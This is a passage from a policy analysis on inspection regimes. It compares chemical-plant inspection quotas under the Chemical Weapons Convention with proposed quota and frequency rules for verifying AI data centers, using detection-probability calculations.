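Inspectors found mostly paperwork problems. They recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections they recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Three more visits were to plants that were open to inspection only because of errors in the declarations. These results are weak evidence that no plant was cheating, because inspectors took and analysed samples on only six visits and hosts had five days to prepare for inspections of most plants.

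### Which countries and which plants

Governments have not agreed on what an "equitable" distribution of inspections is. Suppose the OPCW shared 137 inspections of other facilities equally among 80 countries. Each country would receive about 1.7 a year, so each plant would be inspected about once every three years in a country with five plants, but less than once every 580 years in a country with 1,000.

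If inspections were instead proportional to the number of plants, the country with 1,000 would receive 31 a year and the one with five would receive one every six or seven years. But the ceiling would limit the larger country to 20, and the other 11 would have to go to other countries. The ceiling thus makes a plant in a very large industry less likely to be inspected than one in a medium-sized industry. In 2025 the OPCW's 200 industry inspections took place in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), so about half the countries with eligible plants received none.

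The choice between classes of plant also affects how the inspection burden is shared among countries. In 2025 the OPCW made seven more Schedule 2 inspections than in 2024 and seven fewer inspections of other facilities. Schedule 2 sites open to inspection are in only 24 countries, and no national ceiling limits their inspections, while other facilities are in 80 countries. A shift towards Schedule 2 therefore concentrates inspections in fewer countries. Each Schedule 2 inspection also takes more than twice as many inspector days as an inspection of another facility.

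The argument for that shift is that Schedule 2 chemicals are closer to weapons, and the annex requires inspectors to consider the risk each chemical poses. However, other facilities make up 88 percent of the sites open to inspection, and some could be adapted to make banned chemicals. Among these facilities, inspectors could concentrate on the plants that handle phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The annex allowed member states to decide how to divide effort between these plants and the rest, and otherwise left the choice to the OPCW's staff. In 2024 governments were still discussing how to assess risk at Schedule 2 sites, how well the selection of other facilities was working and whether to lengthen the notice of inspections.

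States agree more on raising the total. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the member states' annual conference, called for a return to 241 inspections and described this as a restoration, not an increase. India may have felt that the smaller total had not relieved it much, since its own inspections fell only from 25 in 2019 to 22 in 2022, while the worldwide number fell by a third. However, India received 14 inspections in 2024. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supported going back to 241.

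In November 2025 the conference approved a budget with 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). Inspections rise by 15 percent between the two years, while the verification budget, which also covers other work, rises by 3 percent. India suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short.

In March 2026 the Director-General warned that the 210 inspections planned for the year might not be feasible because of insecurity, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that by November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Under the CFE Treaty, a state that wanted to inspect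 could pay for its own team's travel and use its share of the quota. Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention depend instead on a common budget, so one large contributor can reduce them everywhere by not paying in full, even if it refuses no inspectors.

### Challenge inspections outside the limits

A state that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at any location on another member's territory, declared or undeclared. These inspections do not count towards the plant site limit or the national ceiling. Unlike a host under the CFE Treaty, the accused state cannot refuse, but the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection by a three-quarters majority if it considers the request frivolous or abusive.

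No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Requesting one means publicly accusing another government, and an inspection that finds nothing can weaken the accuser's case, as Lippitz and Strait warned. The right to request one may still deter some violations, but this is impossible to measure because no state has used it. The OPCW continues to train its inspectors for challenge inspections.

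Governments have preferred to ask for explanations. In 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin used the convention's clarification procedure to question Sudan, where chemical weapons were allegedly used in the civil war. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used it to question Russia, according to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The five had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. A clarification request obliges the other state to reply but does not give inspectors access to any site.

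The Executive Council set a special inspection frequency for Syria in November 2016. It ordered two inspections a year at each of two sites of a government research centre, Barzah and Jamrayah, on dates chosen by the OPCW and with access to every room. Two rounds a year from 2017 would have made 16 by the end of 2024, but inspectors had completed only 11. They cancelled the twelfth that December because security was worsening as the government fell.

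## Deciding what to count at AI data centers and how long a visit's findings last

An agreement on AI data centers would need its own definition of a site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has for chemical plants. Any inspection rule based on that definition would have to work for data centers that can quadruple their computing power in a year and change what they compute within hours.

### Building, campus, operator or computing power

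Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks data centers through satellite images and permits. It counts neighbouring buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and run chips specialised for AI. Its rule of thumb is that the buildings should be less than ten kilometres apart, which is similar to the CFE Treaty's 15-kilometre rule for merging battalions. A treaty could instead count each building, each operator or the total computing power.

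Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had three AI buildings operating by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and one unconfirmed report suggests it could grow to 50. The campus would count as three units now and perhaps 50 later under a treaty that counted buildings, but as one unit throughout under a treaty that counted campuses. Builders also cleared land for a third zone that lacks the cooling AI chips need, so negotiators would have to decide whether inspectors could search it.

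A host can merge units to reduce the number counted, or split them so that each falls below a size threshold. Suppose a treaty covers only units with at least 50,000 chips, and a company has 120,000 identical chips in six buildings, three at each of two places 12 kilometres apart.

| Counting unit | Units | After merging | Units above the threshold | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
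| Campus | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Operator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Computing power, one unit per 10,000 chips | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The company could join the three buildings at each place under one roof. It could turn the two campuses into one by building a small hall halfway between them. It could also sell half of each campus to another firm, which would leave four campuses of 30,000 chips, or divide itself into three companies with 40,000 chips each. None of this changes the country's total computing power, the measure in the last row.

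Counting by operator is also ambiguous because the owner of the chips is often not the user. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of a large site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. It lists three users for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

Computing power is the hardest unit to manipulate by rearranging sites, but it is also hard to check from outside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate of the computing power at a Huawei site at Wuhu by almost half after revising its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's electrical power barely changed. A sensible compromise would be to base a state's total amount of inspection on computing power and to use the campus as the place inspectors visit.

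### The largest sites in 2026

In early December 2026, Epoch's database covered 99 AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power capacity for the computing equipment itself. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. The table lists the five largest sites and, for comparison, Horinger.

| Data center | Country | Hardware owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
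|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | United States | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger | China | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

The United States has the most sites in the database, including 15 in Texas. One Malaysian site had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April, more than three times Horinger's current total. Only three of the 86 sites Epoch covered in September were Chinese, but Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses an older Epoch dataset running to 2025, gives the United States 77.6 percent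 of recorded computing power and China 10.8 percent.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Abilene went from about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025 to just over a million in November 2026. Companies also convert older sites, as Meta did in early 2025 with Prometheus, which began as a conventional data center in 2017, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A treaty would therefore have to require frequent updates to its list of declared sites and reports of conversions as well as new buildings.

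### What a size threshold leaves out

The 99 sites hold about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch mostly looks for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts and often misses smaller ones. A treaty with a 100-megawatt threshold could therefore leave out a large part of the world's AI chips, although some of the chips missing from Epoch's count are probably in big sites it has not found.

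Such a threshold would also exempt sites big enough for major training runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 operations as a standard level above which governments give a training run extra scrutiny. A site of just under 100 megawatts with the same chips as Abilene would have about 124,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days at 40 percent of their peak speed.

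A lower threshold helps, but a state could spread one training run over several exempt sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each doing the work of one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30 percent more, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Each small site would need only about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, so its power use would not stand out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also assumes that training will work across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and concludes that rules must reach small data centers. Harack and colleagues call this assumption pessimistic and chose it so that their proposals would still work if it proved true.

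A very low threshold in megawatts would cover hundreds of data centers that have no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. A threshold based on the number of AI chips avoids this. Scher and Thiergart would also track the chips themselves from the fewer than 20 factories that make them, so that a site's size would matter less.

### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can establish what equipment a site has more easily than how it has been used. They can count chips, compare serial numbers with a registry, examine seals and check that cameras still cover the racks and exits.

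Inspectors can also check the wiring. Large training runs need chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot answering questions in text needs much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could confirm this from the cables and network switches without seeing any code. But the limits might also rule out permitted uses that require chips to exchange more data, such as generating video.

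To learn how chips are being used, inspectors could start with records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as how many hours each customer used which chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this method as usable now, but the records cover one provider at a time and leave out companies that run their own chips. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. This software has reached 95 percent accuracy in tests with cooperative users, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation.

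The most direct check is to repeat part of a recorded job and see whether the result matches. This requires access to code and models that a government may consider among its most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose repeating the work in a separate data center that both sides trust, which could take years to build.

### Sampling the chips

Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips the operator has declared instead of every chip, as Scher and Thiergart propose. The operator should hand over a list of serial numbers and positions before learning which chips the inspectors will choose.

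The sampling formula for sites also works for chips. If 5,000 of 100,000 declared chips are missing, a random sample of 45 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance, inspectors need to check about 230 chips if 1,000 are missing and about 2,300 if 100 are missing.

A sample from the list cannot reveal chips that the operator never declared. To find those, inspectors also have to choose racks at random and check that every chip in them is on the list.

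A state could try to avoid detection by taking a few chips from many sites. Suppose it removes 250 chips from each of 20 sites that have 100,000 each, again 5,000 in total. If inspectors check 45 chips at each of the 20 sites, they still have an 89 percent chance of finding a missing chip. If they visit only three sites, their chance falls to 29 percent.

An operator could also copy a serial number onto a different chip. Some chips, including the H100, contain a secret digital key that could prove their identity, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect the key from a capable government. Until chips can do that, inspectors would need to examine some of them physically.

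### How quickly the findings go out of date

A count of chips is accurate on the day of the visit, but how long it stays useful depends on how quickly the host can move chips or break the rules without moving them.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity. The time it needs for a training run of 10^26 operations is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

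10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

This figure serves the same purpose as the IAEA's conversion times for nuclear material. The table shows that it varies greatly between sites, even at the same 40 percent use.

| Site | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 5,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second | 19 months |
| 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations a second | 29 days |
| Horinger | 18 days |
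| Colossus 2 | 1 day |

These times are shrinking. If the largest site keeps doubling its computing power every seven months, the time it needs for a given run will halve just as often. Better training methods also reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three a year according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, if a model takes 29 days to train on the 100,000 chips, an equally capable one trained a year later would take about ten days on the same chips.

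Moving chips takes longer than starting a forbidden run. An operator can change what the chips are running with a few commands, and nothing visible leaves the building. A state that removed 5,000 chips would need another site with enough power, cooling and network connections. At Horinger, previous buildings took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to near-full operation, and Epoch allows three months to install the servers in a finished building. A state with an empty hall ready could perhaps move the chips within days or weeks, but trucks and new cooling equipment might reveal the move.

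A count of chips might therefore stay useful for weeks or months, especially if cameras monitor the exits, but an observation of what the chips are running may be out of date by the next morning. If inspectors could recognise a forbidden run only while it was in progress, 12 visits a year on random dates would have a 63 percent chance of catching one that lasted 29 days. For a one-day run at Colossus 2, the chance would be 3 percent.

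### Records that last until the next visit

Visits can be much less frequent if a forbidden run leaves evidence behind. On a fixed schedule, the longest interval that is sure to include a visit while the evidence exists is:

Longest interval = length of the run + time the evidence lasts afterwards

| Evidence | 29-day run | 1-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None after the run ends | 29 days | 1 day |
| Records kept for 90 days | 119 days | 91 days |
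| Records kept for a year | 394 days | 366 days |

Without records, inspectors would have to be at the largest sites almost constantly. With a year's reliable records, they could visit annually and still find evidence of a training run that lasted a day. But they might find it up to a year later, after the state had already put the model to use. Sending the records to inspectors continuously, as some IAEA cameras send their images, would shorten the delay.

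The operator must not be able to alter the records unnoticed. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace, because nobody can make equipment completely tamper-proof against a government. The H100 already counts its operations, but these counters are meant for finding faults, and an operator might falsify them through the chip's software. Secure counters inside new chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart think a sealed box containing an existing chip and a separate monitoring processor could be ready for production within about two years.

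Records also have to be nearly complete. A 29-day run uses 8 percent of a site's yearly capacity, so an operator has to account for more than 92 percent of its chips' time to rule one out. At Colossus 2, where the same run takes a day, that figure rises to more than 99.7 percent. False entries would also be harder to find at Colossus 2. If inspectors re-ran randomly chosen portions of the recorded work, they would need about 28 for a 90 percent chance of exposing a disguised 29-day run, but more than 800 for a one-day run.

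Limits on the wiring between groups of chips could make the evidence last longer at lower cost. A group of 128 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40 percent use, would take about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. As long as seals and cameras showed that nobody had reconnected the groups, inspectors would not need to know what each one was running. This works only if training continues to need fast connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that new methods might get around the limits.

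### What a visit costs

The length of a visit depends mostly on the sample size. If two inspectors take ten minutes to reach and check each chip together, 45 chips take them seven and a half hours, or about two inspector days, and 230 chips take almost five working days, or about ten inspector days. Checking wiring, cameras and records would add to this. A visit to a chemical plant takes eight to 21 inspector days, so 15 would be a reasonable first guess for a large data center. Visiting each of Epoch's 99 sites once a year would then take about 1,500 inspector days.

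The host could lose far more if inspectors interrupted its work. Epoch puts the cost of servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $21 billion for Abilene. If that equipment has a useful life of four years, a complete shutdown would waste nearly $15 million of its value each day. Stopping 45 racks of 72 chips each for an hour, at a site with roughly 400,000 chips, would waste only about $5,000. Companies would therefore have good reason to insist on rules that let inspectors check a few racks at a time.

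Officials who enforce limits on chip exports need some of the same information. Ansari points out that the US controls rely on officials to confirm who is using a chip after its sale and to detect resale through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Belfield suggests that data center inspections could also help show that nobody had smuggled or diverted chips, so one check of serial numbers could serve both purposes.

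Governments could also reduce the number of visits by encouraging small owners to keep their chips in shared facilities. Scher and Thiergart note that universities and start-ups could still own and use the chips. Shared facilities would also be easier to equip with cameras and secure exits.

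## Choosing between a quota and a frequency rule for AI data centers

To compare a quota with a frequency rule, suppose a state has 40 declared AI data centers and one of them carries out a forbidden 30-day training run, about as long as the 29-day run in the earlier example. Inspectors arrive at random times. They always recognise the run if they visit that site while it is in progress, and they find nothing afterwards.

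### One violation under both rules

Suppose that under a quota the inspectors pick a site at random for each visit. A visit then has a 1 in 40 chance of going to the right site and a 30 in 365 chance of falling during the run. For Q visits a year, N sites and a violation lasting D days:

Detection probability under a quota = 1 − (1 − (1/N) × (D/365))^Q

Under a frequency rule of f visits a year to each site, the violating site is certain to receive f visits, so only the timing is left to chance:

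Detection probability under a frequency rule = 1 − (1 − D/365)^f

The table applies the formulas to 40 sites and then to 80. Six visits to 40 sites match the CFE Treaty's long-run rate of 15 percent, and 18 visits was New START's annual quota.

| Rule | Visits, 40 sites | Detection probability | Visits, 80 sites | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 6 | 6 | 1% | 6 | 0.6% |
| Quota of 18 | 18 | 4% | 18 | 2% |
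| Quota of 160 | 160 | 28% | 160 | 15% |
| Four visits to each site | 160 | 29% | 320 | 29% |

The number of visits affects the chance of detection far more than the choice between a quota and a frequency rule. With 160 visits to 40 sites, the two rules give almost the same chance. The quota does slightly worse because sites are chosen at random, so some get more than four visits and others fewer. Raising the quota from six visits to 160 makes detection more than 20 times as likely.

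The choice between a fixed quota and a frequency rule determines which side is worse off as the number of sites grows. If the number doubles, a fixed quota leaves the host's burden unchanged but cuts the inspecting state's chance of detection almost in half. The frequency rule keeps that chance at 29 percent but requires the host to accept twice as many visits. At the earlier rough estimate of 15 inspector days a visit, the total rises from 2,400 to 4,800 inspector days a year. A percentage quota, set here at 400 percent of sites, would also rise to 320 visits a year.

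The frequency rule adjusts only for growth in the number of sites. If the violating site doubled its computing power, it could finish the same run in 15 days, and four visits a year would have only a 15 percent chance of catching it. Inspectors would need eight visits a year to get back to 29 percent.

Even a 29 percent chance is low, and raising it to 90 percent would take 27 random visits a year to each site, or 1,080 in all. Visiting each site every 30 days would take only about half as many visits, and one would always fall within a 30-day run, but an operator who knew the dates could pause the run on the day of the visit.

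### The same case with lasting records

Inspectors need far fewer visits if evidence of a training run remains after it ends. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in their memory, and that companies keep a full account of how they trained each model. Inspectors would later take a random sample of chips and check that the saved copies matched a declared training run, so they could find a forbidden run from the past few months. The method needs chips with secure built-in software, but many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary features.

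If every site keeps tamper-evident records for a year, evidence of the 30-day run exists for 395 days from its start, so one visit to each site a year, or 40 visits in total, is enough to find it. The treaty would have to limit the gap between visits to 395 days, because a rule of one visit per calendar year would allow visits in January of one year and December of the next, nearly two years apart.

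The drawback is late detection. With visits a year apart, inspectors would arrive on average six months after the run began, and at worst 11 months after it ended. Four evenly spaced visits a year would cut the longest delay to two months after the end of the run. The extra 120 visits would only make detection earlier, since 40 visits already make it certain. Fixed inspection dates would also do less harm than before, because pausing a run does not erase its records.

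Records also weaken the main objection to a fixed quota. If the state doubled its sites from 40 to 80, a quota of 160 visits a year could still cover each site twice, so the state would not escape detection. But even with records, 18 visits to different sites would have only a 45 percent chance of finding the violation among 40 sites, and a 22.5 percent chance among 80.

Daley argues that discovery after a company has trained and copied a model provides "information, not a warning". Daley wants evidence collected during training and a fast procedure for challenges. Late discovery would deter only a government that fears the penalty.

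### The case for a quota

Under a quota, the host knows the maximum number of inspections it will have to accept each year. This matters to a government whose data centers may serve its intelligence agencies as well as its companies. With a quota of 18 visits a year, it could expect about 270 inspector days, however many sites it built.

However, the number of visits is a poor measure of how much a rival learns. Daley warns that records can reveal secrets, and that future AI systems may extract more from them than today's can. One visit that copies a site's logs may reveal more than ten that count its chips. A ceiling on visits therefore gives little protection unless the treaty also limits what inspectors can take away. Belfield suggests letting inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

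*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily, so mutual access would change little. This argument is less convincing for military sites, where fewer people know the secrets and security is tighter.

Another advantage of a quota is reciprocity, as under the INF Treaty and New START. *Trust but Quantify*, a study by Wan, Miars and colleagues from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, offers some support for this. It scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements, and START I, New START and the INF Treaty scored highest. The study attributes this to political symmetry, since both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks.

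Equal numbers of visits, though, do not give both countries equal assurance. Suppose the United States has 60 declared sites, China has 20, and each must accept 80 visits a year. If a violation were a 30-day run that left no lasting records, the United States would have a 28 percent chance of catching a Chinese one, while China would have a 10 percent chance of catching an American one. Four visits a year to each site would give both countries a 29 percent chance, but the United States would have to accept 240 visits and China only 80. The two governments would have to decide whether fairness means equal numbers of visits or equal chances of detection.

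The best argument for a quota is that inspectors can choose sites based on intelligence. If an agency narrowed the run's location to five sites and had a 60 percent chance of being right, visiting all five promptly would be twice as likely to detect the run as making 160 random visits over a year.

Good leads may be rare, however. As Shavit notes, harmful and beneficial training runs need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. An agency would probably need a human source or intercepted messages to find the right site in time. To let inspectors act on such leads, a treaty can allow a few visits beyond those set by a frequency rule.

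### The case for a frequency rule

Under a frequency rule, inspectors visit every site. With a quota of 18 visits a year, they miss at least 22 of the 40 sites each year. Even if they made 160 visits and chose the site at random each time, they would miss about 11 of 80 sites. A host that noticed which sites inspectors tended to ignore could use those for a forbidden run.

But a fixed number of visits per site is itself a small quota, and it can run out like a national one. The treaty could instead give each site a 4 in 365 chance of a visit every day, but about 2 percent of sites would then receive no visits in a year.

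A frequency rule also adjusts to new construction without another negotiation, but the inspectorate then has to find more people. If each inspector could spend 100 days a year at data centers, the inspectorate would need 24 inspectors for 40 sites and 48 for 80. Ansari considers periodic and surprise inspections usable now but warns that they are labor-intensive. Recruitment may also be difficult. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the Alva Myrdal Centre, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. If governments did not fund the extra visits, the budget would act as a quota, as it has for chemical plants.

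Companies would have their own reason to prefer a frequency rule. Under a national quota, inspectors could make most of their visits to one company, disrupting its work more than its competitors'. A rule requiring four visits to every site would remove the suspicion that inspectors had singled out a company. But a treaty with a quota could protect companies more simply by limiting visits to any one site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

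Giving every site the same number of visits would also burden companies unequally. A company with a million chips on one campus would receive four visits, while one with the same number spread across ten campuses would receive 40. The rule would therefore reward companies for concentrating their chips, which makes inspection cheaper but allows a single site to complete a forbidden run in less time.

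### What analysts have proposed

Most recent proposals prioritize continuous monitoring and contain little about the number of visits. The Alva Myrdal Centre's studies came from an April 2026 event where about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students used its treaty data to draw lessons for AI.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation with two main layers of monitoring. The first would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as data volunteered by companies. The second would be on-site inspections, which would follow an anomaly or a government's request, or take place routinely at the largest facilities. Unusual computing activity could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Reluctance to make such accusations is the main reason states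 have never requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the trigger were set too low, however, inspectors would have to investigate many false alarms.

The evidence for putting continuous monitoring first comes from a comparison of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. International organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The comparison covers only what negotiators chose, so it can't show which method caught more violations. Much of the difference may also come from the IAEA and the test ban organisation, whose tasks suit permanent cameras and sensors.

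The centre's studies disagree about who should inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will not be enough. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, recommend starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and preparing an international inspectorate for later. They found that in 95 percent of the bilateral mechanisms, states inspected each other directly. That is about what one would expect, since two states rarely need to create an organisation to inspect each other.

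None of the three studies proposes a number of routine visits. Wan and colleagues' score uses six features, such as the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically, but not the number of inspections. On this scale, New START would have scored the same with two inspections a year as with 18. In the worked case, a reduction of that size would lower the chance of detection from 4 percent to less than half a percent.

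The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published more detailed plans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report suggests that inspectors could visit data centers under an arrangement like START, but does not specify how many times. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead requires "continuous on-site verification" at every declared group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

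A technical body would choose the methods, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. If these could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Sensitive facilities could have more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors.

The draft's low limit on training helps explain why it does not rely on periodic visits. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 used in the previous section. The table shows the draft's estimates of how long such a run would take and the chance that four random visits a year would catch it in progress.

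| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach the banned level | Chance that four visits a year catch the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 79% |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.1% |

Under this limit, a 30-day violation would take place at a site with only about 390 H100-equivalents. At the largest sites, either a quota or a frequency rule would work only with continuous monitoring or lasting records.

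The draft also controls the number of sites. States would have to update their lists of chips at least every 90 days and, if the technical body asked, move chips into fewer facilities. These rules would limit the cost of continuous monitoring, but the draft does not estimate how many inspectors the monitoring would take.

It does cap challenge inspections at 20 a year on any party's territory. Each would need the consensus of an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. An earlier public version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same limit but let a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. Its commentary describes many of the numbers as guesses.

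Whether 20 inspections a year is enough depends on the size of the hidden site. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many inspections, guided by electricity data, it would take to find undeclared AI chips in the United States. A group of 16 H100s uses about as much electricity as 20 homes, and an operator could hide it behind the meter of a larger business. In many scenarios, finding a network of such groups would take around 30,000 inspections a year, or 1,500 times the draft's limit. Domestic officials would presumably carry out most of these inspections, since the draft expects them to search for hidden chips.

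A single hidden site with 20,000 H100s would be a more realistic target for foreign inspectors. Parshall finds only about 50 industrial sites in the United States that use enough power to conceal one. With twenty inspections a year, inspectors could visit 40 of them in two years if the council approved every inspection. For declared data centers, Parshall assumes that a treaty would provide some inspection regime.

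Choussat and Khoja would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to buildings, work records and internal messages. They believe this could begin without new technology. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The proposals also differ on secrecy. Choussat and Khoja accept that inspectors would see a great deal, while Harack and colleagues look for methods that governments could use even at their most sensitive sites. Neither proposal includes the number of inspectors a data center would need.

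### A rule that combines the two

Negotiators could use a frequency rule for the largest sites and a quota for everything else. Suppose ten of the state's 40 sites are large, and the 40 together have ten million H100-equivalents. The treaty could then require:

- four visits a year to each large site, or 40 in all;
- a national reserve of one short-notice visit for every 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 20 visits, which the inspecting state could use at any declared site.

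The total would be 60 visits, compared with 160 if every site received four. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspections often come at short notice and at random times, and that inspectors check a random sample at the site. The reserve would suit this approach and still let the inspecting state act on intelligence.

The treaty would require both numbers to be recalculated whenever the host updated its list of sites, for example every 90 days, as in MIRI's draft. The next table shows what would happen if the host doubled its number of sites and its computing power. All rows but the last assume that reserve visits are spread at random over all sites. The last row assumes year-long records and that each reserve visit goes to a different small site.

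| | 40 sites, 10 large | 80 sites, 20 large |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to large sites | 40 | 80 |
| Reserve visits | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 120 |
| Chance of catching a 30-day run at a large site | 32% | 32% |
| Chance of catching it at a small site | 4% | 4% |
| Chance at a small site with year-long records | 67% | 67% |

At large sites, year-long records would make detection certain, as long as the four visits were reasonably spread out.

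New sites would also need a first inspection outside the reserve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a data center's design during construction, when inspectors can make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

If annual talks on the numbers failed, the same formula would apply to the latest list of sites from 1 January. This would prevent a dispute over one visit from stopping all the others, which happened with flights under the Open Skies Treaty. It is also better than repeating the previous year's total, which would be too low after a year of rapid building.

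The combined rule has several weak points, most obviously the small sites. Without lasting records, a host could move its violation to one of them and face only a 4 percent chance of detection. It could also split a large campus into sites below the threshold, as in the previous section's example, to avoid the four guaranteed visits.

The adjustment for growth depends on the host's own figures. If the host stopped reporting, the number of visits would stay the same while its computing power grew. The treaty could assume that computing power rose 10 percent for every missed quarterly report, which would give the host a reason to keep its list up to date. The inspecting state could also use up the reserve early, as states did with Russia's Vienna Document quota in 2014, and have no visits left for a later alarm.

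Automatic growth would also weaken the host's ceiling on visits. If computing power doubled every year, the reserve would rise from 20 visits to 640 in five years. Negotiators could limit the growth in total visits to 50 percent a year. A host with 60 visits would then know it faced at most 90 the next year. But if the host doubled its sites and computing power in that year, 80 of the 90 visits would go to large sites, leaving only ten in reserve.

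Finally, a default formula can go out of date. If better training methods or faster chips made four visits a year too few, the host could block any increase. If the formula required more visits than the risk justified, the inspecting state could block a reduction. The treaty could let the formula expire after three years unless both sides renewed it, but either side could then end the inspections by refusing to renew.
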